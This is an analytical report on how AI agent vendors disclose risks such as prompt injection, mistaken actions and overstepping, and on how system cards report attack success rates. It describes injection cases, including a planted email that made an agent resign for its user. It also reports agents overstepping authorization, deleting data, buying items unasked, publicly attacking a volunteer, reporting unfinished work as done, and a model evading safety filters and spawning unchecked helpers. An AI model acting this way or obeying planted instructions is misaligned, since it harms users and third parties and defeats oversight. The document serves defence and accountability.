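# What Vendors' Risk Disclosures for AI Agents Accomplish, and Whom They Protect

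## What a risk disclosure for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions for a person. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can click buttons, send messages, buy things, delete files and run code. A risk disclosure is any statement by a vendor, the company that makes and sells the agent, about what can go wrong with its product. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all tell their customers that a stranger can take over an agent by planting text where the agent will read it.

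A candid warning about an AI agent's risks may help the user. It may also leave the user to pay for an accident, give the user's lawyer a statement to quote against the vendor, or have no effect because nobody read it. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what the products do, how they fail, and where vendors describe those failures.

### The product

An agent product is software in which a model acts for the user as well as answering. For example, a small dental practice might use an agent to look after its inbox. Every morning the receptionist asks it to answer routine messages, reorder supplies and clear out junk mail. To do this, the agent has to read whatever arrives, send mail in the practice's name, pay with the practice's card and delete messages.

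Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the support page for an agent that works with a user's files, browser and apps, sorts an agent's tools into two groups. Read tools let the model take in content, such as an inbox or a screenshot. Write tools let it make changes, such as creating a calendar entry, deleting a file or running a command. The dental agent has both, and much of what follows depends on that combination.

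Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, required an agent to work with little supervision, pursue a goal through several steps, change things in its surroundings rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with tools attached, five worked mainly by operating a browser or a computer, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses automate office work. Nearly all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two agents can share a model but carry different risks, for example if only one of them can spend money.

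### How agents go wrong

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, carries instructions that the agent then follows. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that OpenAI staged against its own browser agent. The attacker, a program OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses, planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

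The user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey, so the attacker needs no password or browser flaw. Anthropic names two conditions for a successful attack: the agent can read material from outside the sources the user trusts, and it can take actions that could hurt the user. Removing either condition makes an attack harder, but an email agent that could not read mail from strangers, or could not act on the mail it read, would be of little use to a dental practice. Vendors do not promise a cure, and OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Anthropic raised the problem in October 2024, before most of the products existed, in *Developing a computer use model*, its account of the first Claude model that could operate a computer.

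Other failures need no attacker, and the simplest is a mistaken action. In that same account, Anthropic reported that Claude had accidentally stopped a long screen recording during a demonstration and lost all the footage. Two years later, William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026).

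Baude got his files back because Dropbox had copies. Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as whether the action was wrong. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up a downloads folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is reasonable, but the same instruction may not justify deleting the file permanently. Emails and purchases often can't be undone either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 published incidents involving AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for even attentive supervision to help much.

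Last, an agent may do more than its user asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. Wang and colleagues counted 261 incidents in which a system overstepped what the user thought they had delegated. In 91 of these, the agent was working largely on its own. The count covers only incidents that reached the press and the incident databases, so it can't be used to calculate how often agents overstep.

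*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overstep, using 286 tasks built from 44 real cases and 6,864 runs across four models. The agents went outside the user's instructions in 19.2% of runs. They did so more often under the ordinary pressures of the task (23.5%) than when the test planted malicious text (17.6%), and telling the models to reason harder made almost no difference. The tasks came from known failures and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action open, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday office work. But a warning that focuses on hijacking leaves out a hazard that was more frequent in this test.

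Users may not notice an agent's failures in time. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to spot. This is a problem for any warning that mainly advises users to watch the agent.

### Where vendors disclose the risks

Vendors write about these hazards in six kinds of document. The last column below concerns US law.

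| Document | Who writes it | Intended reader | Legal duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support page | The vendor | Users and office administrators | No general duty |
| Developer documentation | The vendor of the model or tool | Programmers at other companies | No general duty |
| Consent dialog | The vendor, or the company whose product contains the agent | Whoever switches the feature on | No general duty |
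| System card | The developer of the model or agent | Researchers, officials, business customers | In part, under state laws on the most advanced models |
| Terms of service | The vendor's lawyers | Users and business customers, as parties to a contract | No general duty |
| Securities filing | The company's management and lawyers | Investors | Yes, for public companies |

Even without a general duty to disclose risks, vendors have a legal reason to write support pages and dialogs that no statute requires. Where product-liability law applies, a court can find a product defective because its warnings were inadequate (lawyers call this a failure-to-warn claim), so a vendor that stays silent risks being held liable.

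The first three kinds of document form a chain. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* is documentation for integrators, businesses that build a vendor's model or tool into their own products for other people. In it, Anthropic describes the danger of prompt injection and asks integrators to tell their users about the risks and get their consent. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers the same model and asks much the same of its customers. Organisations that only use an agent may add another link. Dartmouth College, for example, has written its own version of Anthropic's advice, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. Two or three organisations may therefore have had the chance to shorten or drop a warning before it reaches the receptionist.

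A consent dialog may warn only the person who turns a feature on, and not the other people who use the same computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting, off by default, that gives agents their own account and workspace on the computer. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*, the dialog warns of possible effects on the device's security. If a dentist accepts it on an office computer, the receptionist who shares that computer may never see the warning. Newer preview versions do ask again when an agent tries to open files in the user's personal folders.

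A system card is a document, published with an AI system, that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 law known as SB 53, requires the developer of a frontier model (roughly, one of the most powerful general-purpose models) to publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report covers basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. A developer can comply by putting all this in a system card. New York has a similar requirement, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as a mirror of California's. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.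 Illinois has also legislated on transparency for frontier models, as AEI notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws apply to models, so they don't cover much of what can go wrong in the dental practice. The California duty arises when a developer releases a model, and a company that gives an existing model an inbox and a payment card does not clearly trigger it. The Act also defines "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, and a wiped inbox is far below that threshold. Perhaps unsurprisingly, developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products in the Index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

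Terms of service are a contract that vendors write to settle in advance who can claim what from whom. They often contain a responsibility clause, which makes the user responsible for what the agent does. Such clauses also appear outside the contract, as at the end of Anthropic's Cowork support page. Securities filings are written for investors. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make investing in them risky, and each such statement is called a risk factor. A company may well mention in a filing that its agent could delete a customer's records, but it would present this as a risk to the share price.

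### Who has a stake

In the dental practice, the receptionist is the user. The practice is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, and it decides which accounts the agent can access. If the agent came as part of a dental software package, the company that makes the package is the integrator, and the receptionist may never have heard of the vendor. One person can hold several of these roles, as a dentist working alone would.

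The patients are third parties, people whom an agent's actions can harm even though they neither use it nor have a contract about it. If the agent forwards their records to an attacker, they will have seen no warning and had no chance to refuse the permission. Wang and colleagues describe a larger incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. In another incident they describe, a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent published a post attacking him by name.

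Investors want to know what accidents and lawsuits could cost the company. Regulators and legislators want to know what the dangers are, and vendors' own documents are an easy place to find out. The vendor wants customers to trust the product and use it carefully, and it wants protection if they sue. A sentence that serves one of these aims can undermine another.

### What a disclosure might do

Vendors state what their warnings are for. *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), for example, says that OpenAI educates users about risky features so that they "can make informed decisions". We need not doubt that this intention is sincere, but a disclosure's effect can fall short of the intention or have little to do with it. The effect is whatever would have gone differently had the vendor published nothing. Five possible effects are worth testing.

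The most obvious purpose of a risk disclosure is to inform users. This works only if the right person sees the warning, reads it, understands it, and can do something useful about it. It fails if a receptionist never sees the warning, or sees it but can't change the agent's permissions.

A disclosure might also deter deployment. A practice that reads about prompt injection could decide against using the agent, or keep it but remove its access to the payment card. Testing this means finding out whether organisations hold back because of what vendors disclose, since they also have other reasons to hold back, such as price, and strong reasons to go ahead.

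A disclosure may also affect liability, or who pays after an accident. A warning or a responsibility clause might move the loss from the vendor to the user or the deployer. Courts decide whether it does, and their answer may differ between a customer who clicked "accept" and a patient who agreed to nothing. This effect doesn't depend on the first, since a warning could count in the vendor's favour even if no one read it.

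A risk disclosure could also count against the vendor. A dated statement that an agent can be hijacked is evidence that the company knew of the danger by that date, which a claimant or an investor may want to prove.

Finally, disclosures might shape regulation. Legislators can require companies to disclose what they already publish, and California came close to doing so when it let a system card count as compliance. Regulation can also narrow disclosures, since a company that knows which topics the law covers has less reason to write about others.

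## What vendors' warnings tell users and developers

A warning about an AI agent has up to five parts. The vendor names a hazard, may indicate how likely it is, asks for precautions, and gets the user's consent at some point. Some vendors add a responsibility clause. This section considers the parts separately because a vendor can be frank in one and vague in another. Someone deciding whether to connect an inbox to an agent needs to know the hazard and its likelihood, while a lawyer will probably look first at the consent and the responsibility clause.

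The table compares five vendors. Microsoft's page covers the Windows setting for agents, and Anthropic's covers Cowork. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* covers a feature that lets the Gemini model operate the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that ChatGPT runs on a remote computer. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and its warnings appear in several places. A dash in Perplexity's row means only that the statements discussed below don't address the point.

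| Warning | Hazard named | Likelihood | Precautions | Consent step | Responsibility clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Windows agents | Data theft, malware, unexpected outputs | None for attacks | Read the page and understand the risks | An administrator turns the feature on for everyone; newer versions ask again about personal folders | None on the page |
| Anthropic, Cowork | Hijacking, with a money transfer as the example; mistakes | "Non-zero" | Ten, from keeping backups to watching for odd behaviour | The user picks an approval mode; permanent deletion always needs a click | Yes |
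| Google, auto browse | Leaked emails and documents, unwanted purchases | None; no guarantee of safety | Monitor tasks, above all sensitive ones | The user approves a plan, then certain steps | Yes |
| OpenAI, cloud browser | Prompt injection, phishing, unintended actions | None; some risk remains | Five short tips | Permission for each new site, then for consequential actions | None on the page |
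| Perplexity, Comet | Prompt injection | Calls the problem unsolved | — | Permission before logins and purchases | — |

### The hazard and the odds

Vendors' warnings are most specific when they describe the hazards. Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document or an app's interface can override the user's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation", meaning stolen files and harmful software. Anthropic describes a user who asks for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells Claude to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. Google lists private documents posted on a public website and Gmail messages sent to an outside service. It also lists errors that need no attacker, such as ordering the wrong quantity, buying something without permission, or reporting an unfinished task as finished. These failures are realistic (OpenAI's staged resignation email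 worked in much the same way), and a vendor trying to hide the danger would not describe it in such detail.

OpenAI has become less specific about prompt injection. Its help page for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, and a malicious comment on a web page directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, and its cloud browser has taken over the browsing work. The cloud browser's page mentions prompt injection once, in a list of things OpenAI tests for, and gives no example. OpenAI explains the term elsewhere, but a receptionist who reads only this page will not learn what it means.

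The warning is shorter, but the product is no safer. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, OpenAI's documentation used to say that the cloud browser would not sign in to any website. Since 25 August 2026, the browser has signed in to websites and kept the session open for later tasks. The old agent also kept its logins.

None of the five gives a figure for the odds of an attack. Anthropic comes closest, saying that "the chances of an attack are still non-zero", which would be true whether the odds were one in a billion or one in two. It is also unclear whether "attack" means any attempt or only a successful one. Google and OpenAI state that their safeguards don't remove all risk, which is true of any safeguard. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* criticizes Microsoft for asking people to understand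 a risk without telling them how likely it is, and the same criticism applies to the others.

Vendors have some reason not to publish a single figure for the odds of a successful attack. The odds depend on what the agent reads, what it can do, and how hard someone is trying, so one number would mislead most users. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, has argued that in this field "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated attacker will keep looking for the gap. A low average rate might therefore reassure the people whom attackers have most reason to target. Still, a vendor could publish how often attacks succeeded in its own tests with the safeguards on, and explain what the tests covered, as some do in system cards. The old ChatGPT agent page referred readers to a system card for details of the agent's safeguards.

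A vendor can also sound more alarming in one place than in another. In a mirrored copy of a help article on Comet's permissions, Perplexity tells users that its layered defences keep the browser "both safe and intuitive to use". PPC Land reported that Perplexity's security team wrote in October 2025 that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". Both statements might be defensible, but the people who most need to read the second are those adjusting permissions. OpenAI's security chief has also called the problem unsolved, in a statement that Willison quotes, but the cloud browser page has nothing so blunt.

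### How Microsoft's wording changed

Microsoft published its page on 16 October 2025 and revised it on 17 November, when the setting reached people who test early versions of Windows. That month Windows Central quoted the company's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications" in *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. Brink's tutorial on a users' forum, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, reproduced more of the text. In that copy, the advice directly follows the statement that the feature is off by default, where someone deciding whether to turn it on would see it.

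The version that Microsoft updated on 5 December no longer has that sentence. It instead recommends that people "read through this information and understand the security implications" of enabling an agent. The wording softened, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have simply swapped one sentence for the other. Windows Latest (2025) was already quoting the milder sentence on 30 November, and TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* treated it as an addition from that month's revision. Both sentences may well have been on the page for a while, in different places, until Microsoft removed the stricter one.

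The deletion removed a condition. Under "Only enable this if you understand," a person who doesn't understand should leave the setting off, but "read and understand" doesn't cover what that person should do. The passage about data theft and malware did not change.

I wouldn't infer a motive from this.

Microsoft's note on the December update mentions only support for new connections between agents and apps, but the same version also describes better control over access to a user's personal folders. In November, the only way to keep agents out of those folders was to turn the whole feature off. By December, users of the newest test builds could choose whether each agent may open them always, never, or only after asking. Microsoft may have thought the stricter advice was no longer needed.

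Microsoft's notices for other agents have changed in a similar direction. In October 2025, *Copilot Web Actions* warned that the agent might make "significant mistakes" and that users should "always monitor its behavior closely". By August 2026, *Get started with Cowork*, for a newer Microsoft agent with the same name as Anthropic's, said that the agent "may make mistakes" and asked users to "please monitor results closely". The notices cover different products, so the second is not a revision of the first. But users who monitor only the results lose the chance to stop the agent before it acts, for example before it sends an email.

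### What the user agrees to

Microsoft's consent dialog is much vaguer about risk than its support page. The dialog, reproduced in the It's FOSS article *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*, lists the six folders the agent will be able to use, from Documents to Music, then warns that the feature "may impact the performance or security of your device". That warning could apply to many kinds of ordinary software. An administrator who accepts without opening the support page knows fairly exactly what access they are granting but has almost no idea of the danger.

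Other vendors ask for consent throughout the task. Google shows the user a plan before the agent starts and aims to ask again before the agent sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data. The agent may hand control back to the user for the last step of a payment. OpenAI separates permission to open a website from permission to do something consequential there, so approving an airline's site doesn't approve the booking. Perplexity's agent asks before it logs in or buys anything, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

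A prompt like this gets better consent than a general warning, because a receptionist can judge whether a particular email should go to a particular address. It works only if the software identifies the action as sensitive, which the vendors don't promise. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask", and still lists purchases without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes.

Users can also turn off many of the requests for approval. OpenAI offers a setting, marked as not recommended, that lets the browser open every website. Anthropic's Cowork has a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which the only check on the agent's actions is a prompt before a permanent deletion.

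### Whether anyone can follow the precautions

Suppose the receptionist at the dental practice sets up Cowork and tries to follow all of Anthropic's advice. Some steps are easy, such as giving Claude its own folder, keeping backups and avoiding unfamiliar plugins. These take a few minutes and keep working when nobody is paying attention.

Keeping the agent away from sensitive data is harder. Anthropic advises caution about giving it personal records, and strongly advises against using its browser tools to handle sensitive information. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers the feature that lets Claude click around the user's screen, advises against processing medical information or using apps that contain other people's personal information. A dental practice's inbox and appointment book contain both. The agent could still place the supply order, but Anthropic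 recommends approving each step of a purchase by hand. If the receptionist scheduled all these tasks for seven every morning, she would be going against the advice not to schedule tasks that send messages or buy things. If she followed all of this advice, the agent would do very little of the work she wanted it for.

Anthropic tells users to give Claude internet access only to sites they trust. In the same passage, it explains that the network permissions don't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or Claude in Chrome. The fetching tool has its own limits, and owners of company accounts can turn off web search and Claude in Chrome. Still, a user who restricts the network permissions without reading about these exceptions would overestimate the protection.

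Anthropic concedes that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and asks them to look instead for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention. Users can notice such patterns without checking every command, but only if they are watching and know which behavior is unexpected. An agent looking for the cheapest gloves, for example, will open websites the user didn't mention even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that a hijacked Claude could act before the user notices, and the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected the worst failures to be the hardest to spot.

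Vendors also sell these products on the promise that users don't need to watch them. Anthropic's computer-use page advertises that "Claude keeps working while you step away" but later asks users to monitor Claude's work. OpenAI tells users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but also says the task can continue after they turn off their phone. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" but allows subscribers to its top plan to run up to 200 tasks a day.

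Even stopping an agent can require knowing which button to press. When Google's assistant Spark uses auto browse for a task, pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel stops the browsing, but Spark may try to finish the task another way, including through a browser on a remote machine. To cancel the task itself, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's text box.

The vendors' best answer is that they don't rely on the reader alone. When a user signs in through OpenAI's secure form, the password goes straight to the remote browser and never reaches the model. Anthropic scans untrusted text for hidden instructions before that text can affect Claude. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) describes containers that restrict which files and internet addresses an agent can reach, and Microsoft says there that its Defender antivirus software looks for prompt injection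 for all Windows customers. A limit that Windows enforces protects the receptionist whether or not she has read the warnings, so it probably helps more than further advice would.

These safeguards differ between vendors and leave gaps. The AI Agent Index found that Perplexity documents defences against prompt injection in Comet, but found no documentation of sandboxing, which means confining a program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. Microsoft's containers were only entering early preview in June 2026, and the company noted that AI models are getting better at escaping from such confinement. More importantly, confinement does little about actions the agent has permission to take. Anthropic acknowledges that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the user's accounts. For example, an agent needs only access to a user's email to resign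 on their behalf. The remaining defences against such harms are the model's training, filters, approval prompts and the user's attention.

### Who answers for the agent

Anthropic ends its Cowork page with a list headed "Your responsibility". The user remains responsible for "all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf", including messages, purchases and anything scheduled tasks do. Google makes the user "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Microsoft's August 2026 notice for Copilot Cowork has a similar sentence. The notice in Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* is almost identical but lacks that sentence.

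The differences in wording could matter after an attack. If a stranger's email takes over the dental agent and it forwards patient records, one could argue that the agent acted on the stranger's behalf, not the practice's. Google's phrase leaves less room for that argument, since the forwarding clearly happened during a task. The phrase also has the odd effect of making the user responsible for a purchase that Google's list of possible errors describes as made without the user's permission. Whether a sentence on a support page binds anyone is a separate legal question.

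A vendor can also push responsibility towards users without a clause assigning it to them. Microsoft's Windows page has no such clause, but it advises users to understand the security implications. PC Gamer read this advice as "shunting the responsibility onto users", who must decide whether to turn the feature on and judge the risk themselves.

### What developers must pass on

Anthropic is blunter with developers than with consumers. In its computer-use documentation, it warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in the material it reads, even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. The company tells developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions, and warns that letting the model log in to applications raises the risk of a bad outcome.

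Some of the advice is detailed enough to prevent a specific accident. Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. If the developer's software asks for approval only once per response, a person might approve the first click and find that a later one has made a payment. Anthropic therefore tells developers who use human confirmation to ask for it before each action in the batch. An end user could not learn about this problem from a support page or fix it.

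Anthropic's instruction to warn end users and get their consent is much less detailed. It is a single sentence that mentions "relevant risks" without specifying which risks are relevant, how prominent the warning should be, or whether one click by an office manager counts as consent for the whole staff. A dental software company could claim to have followed it whether it wrote two careful pages or a single line about AI making mistakes.

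The integrator may also know about a risk that its customers can't see. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that look for prompt injection in what the tool returns. When a filter flags something, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off. Anthropic gives the example of a product with no human in the loop, where nobody is there to catch an attack. Users of such a product have an obvious interest in knowing that the filter is off, but they will find out only if the integrator counts it among the "relevant risks".

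Microsoft asks for less. Its *Application card* for the business version of Copilot Cowork says such cards "can be shared with users or stakeholders impacted by them", which permits a business to pass the information on but doesn't tell it to. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* puts part of the burden on a company's own administrators, telling them to monitor for prompt injection when they use Developer Mode, a feature for connecting custom apps to ChatGPT. Each employee must still link their own account before using such an app. This gives employees a chance to refuse, but they can agree without having heard what could go wrong.

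## What agent system cards measure and leave out

None of the five vendors' warnings gives the odds of a successful attack. Some vendors publish figures on successful attacks in system cards, long documents that a user such as a dental receptionist has no particular reason to open. The usual figure is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but it is easy to misread as a user's chance of an accident.

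### From model cards to agent cards

System cards grew out of model cards, short documents in which a developer describes a trained model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card also covers what surrounds the model, such as filters, instructions and tools, where much of an agent's danger lies.

In 2025 OpenAI published system cards for two agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent. Most of the tests it ran on ChatGPT agent would apply equally to a chatbot. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI tested the agent for compliance with its usage policies, resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), hallucinations, fairness, hacking ability, autonomy, and the ability to help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

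Anthropic now reports agent tests in its models' system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages, about nine of them on prompt injection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The new card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also covers prompt injection and includes work by two outside testers, the research group METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

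### How a vendor arrives at a rate

A vendor that wants to know how easily a stranger can hijack its browser agent must first choose which version to test and whether to leave the safeguards on. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to see what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to see what an ordinary customer gets, and it labels each result accordingly.

Next, the vendor writes scenarios. Each one needs an ordinary task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. OpenAI's staged resignation email scenario had all three. Anthropic groups its tests by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in, and covers coding, operating a computer and browsing.

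The attacks in a test may come from a person, a fixed list of known tricks, or a program that writes new ones, like GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text after each failure, which makes the test much harder than one that uses a fixed list. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 tests in-house but also brought in outside evaluators, whose findings it considers when deciding whether to launch.

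Finally, a success rate depends on what the vendor counts. If a vendor runs 20 attempts on each of 50 scenarios and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 3%. The vendor could instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. That rate is 4% if all 30 successes fell in two scenarios and 60% if they fell in 30 different ones. Any of these figures could accurately describe a test with 30 successes, so a percentage is nearly meaningless unless the vendor says whether it refers to attempts or scenarios.

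### Some published figures

The table lists figures from cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published or updated between February and August 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Both companies have released newer models since, so the table is better evidence of how these figures vary than of how safe today's agents are.

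| Model | Attack | Conditions | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On a coding agent | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On an agent operating a screen | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On an agent operating a screen | By the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On an agent operating a screen | By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
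| Claude Opus 4.8 | On a coding agent | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | On a coding agent | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, by the user | Attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, through material the agent reads | Average of OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

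Opus 4.6 never failed when writing code but failed on nearly one in five attempts when operating a screen. A practice whose agent operates a desktop cannot rely on the coding result.

The two GPT-5.6 rates differ because the attacks come from different people. A direct attack comes from the user, who tries to override the model's rules, and an indirect attack comes from a stranger. The receptionist doesn't want to hijack her own agent, so the 0.05% rate for direct attacks has little to do with her. The rate for indirect attacks does concern her, and it is roughly 75 times higher. Two related models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better on indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

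Anthropic and OpenAI used different attackers on different tasks and may not have counted the same thing, so their figures of 0.41% and 3.77% don't show that Anthropic's agents are nine times safer. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, it is a far better result.

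Comparisons within one company are more reliable, though a single row can still mislead. The coding rate fell by four-fifths between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but in its summary of the agent tests, Anthropic called the two models' vulnerability to attack broadly comparable. It also noted that Fable 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the outside firm Gray Swan. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports its most robust result to date on an external benchmark for indirect attacks, which indicates improvement but not how much risk remains.

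### From a rate to a personal risk

An agent that falls for 1% of attacks has a 99% chance of getting past one hostile page safely. If it reads 100 such pages and the attacks are independent, its chance of getting past all of them safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63%.

The weak step is the assumption that the attacks are independent. Suppose all 100 pages carry the same text, copied from one attacker's template, and the agent reacts to it the same way every time. Then the chance of at least one success stays at 1%, but if the text works, it works on all 100 pages and on every other customer whose agent reads them. The expected number of hijackings is one whether the attacks are independent or copied. A single dental practice is much better off facing the copied attack, but a vendor with a million customers could see a long quiet period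 and then a great many hijackings in one afternoon.

Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first. The vendor may also patch the weakness in the meantime.

The Opus 4.6 results differed greatly from what the formula predicts. If every attempt on the screen-operating agent had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt and near-certainty long before the 200th. Instead, about a fifth of the cases apparently resisted all 200 attempts, presumably because some tasks and some harmful goals are harder to attack than others. The formula would therefore have overstated the risk from repeated attempts, but that risk was still more than four times the single-attempt figure. For the dental practice, the single-attempt figure fits a spammer who sends one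 email to each of thousands of inboxes, and the 200-attempt figure fits someone who wants this practice's patient records and can send it 200 emails.

A reader who wants to turn a success rate into a personal risk also needs to know how often attacks arrive, and the cards are little help with that. Suppose the practice receives 24,000 emails a year and one in a thousand carries a serious attack. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, and treating the 24 attempts as independent, the chance of at least one hijacking in the year is about 60%. If only one email in 100,000 carries an attack, the chance is under 1%. These attack frequencies are invented, but they show that the same published rate is compatible with very different risks. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure success in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

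Vendors could estimate the missing frequency. Their filters already scan much of what agents read, so they could publish how often those filters catch something in each kind of work, though this would not count attacks that slip past. Anthropic publishes a figure from real use for a different failure. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model also started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

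Finally, the reader needs to know what a hijacked agent could do, which depends on its permissions. This is the only part of the calculation the practice can do itself, because it knows the agent's permissions better than any vendor does.

### What a low rate can hide

If none of 200 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attacks succeeded, and a researcher's later targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

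Whether a model shows zero successful attacks also depends on the test. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, and says it knows of no other benchmark that has recorded any against that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the other benchmarks would have had a very different impression of the model.

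When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it included the result of a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards used in the live product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and OpenAI reported 0% for Astra. The company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, adding the concession that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

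Two models with similar safety scores can also behave quite differently for the user. Reco, a security company, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus only 1%. When Opus spotted a planted instruction, it tended to point it out and explain why it was refusing. A receptionist whose agent returns an empty response doesn't learn about the hostile email in her inbox and may try again.

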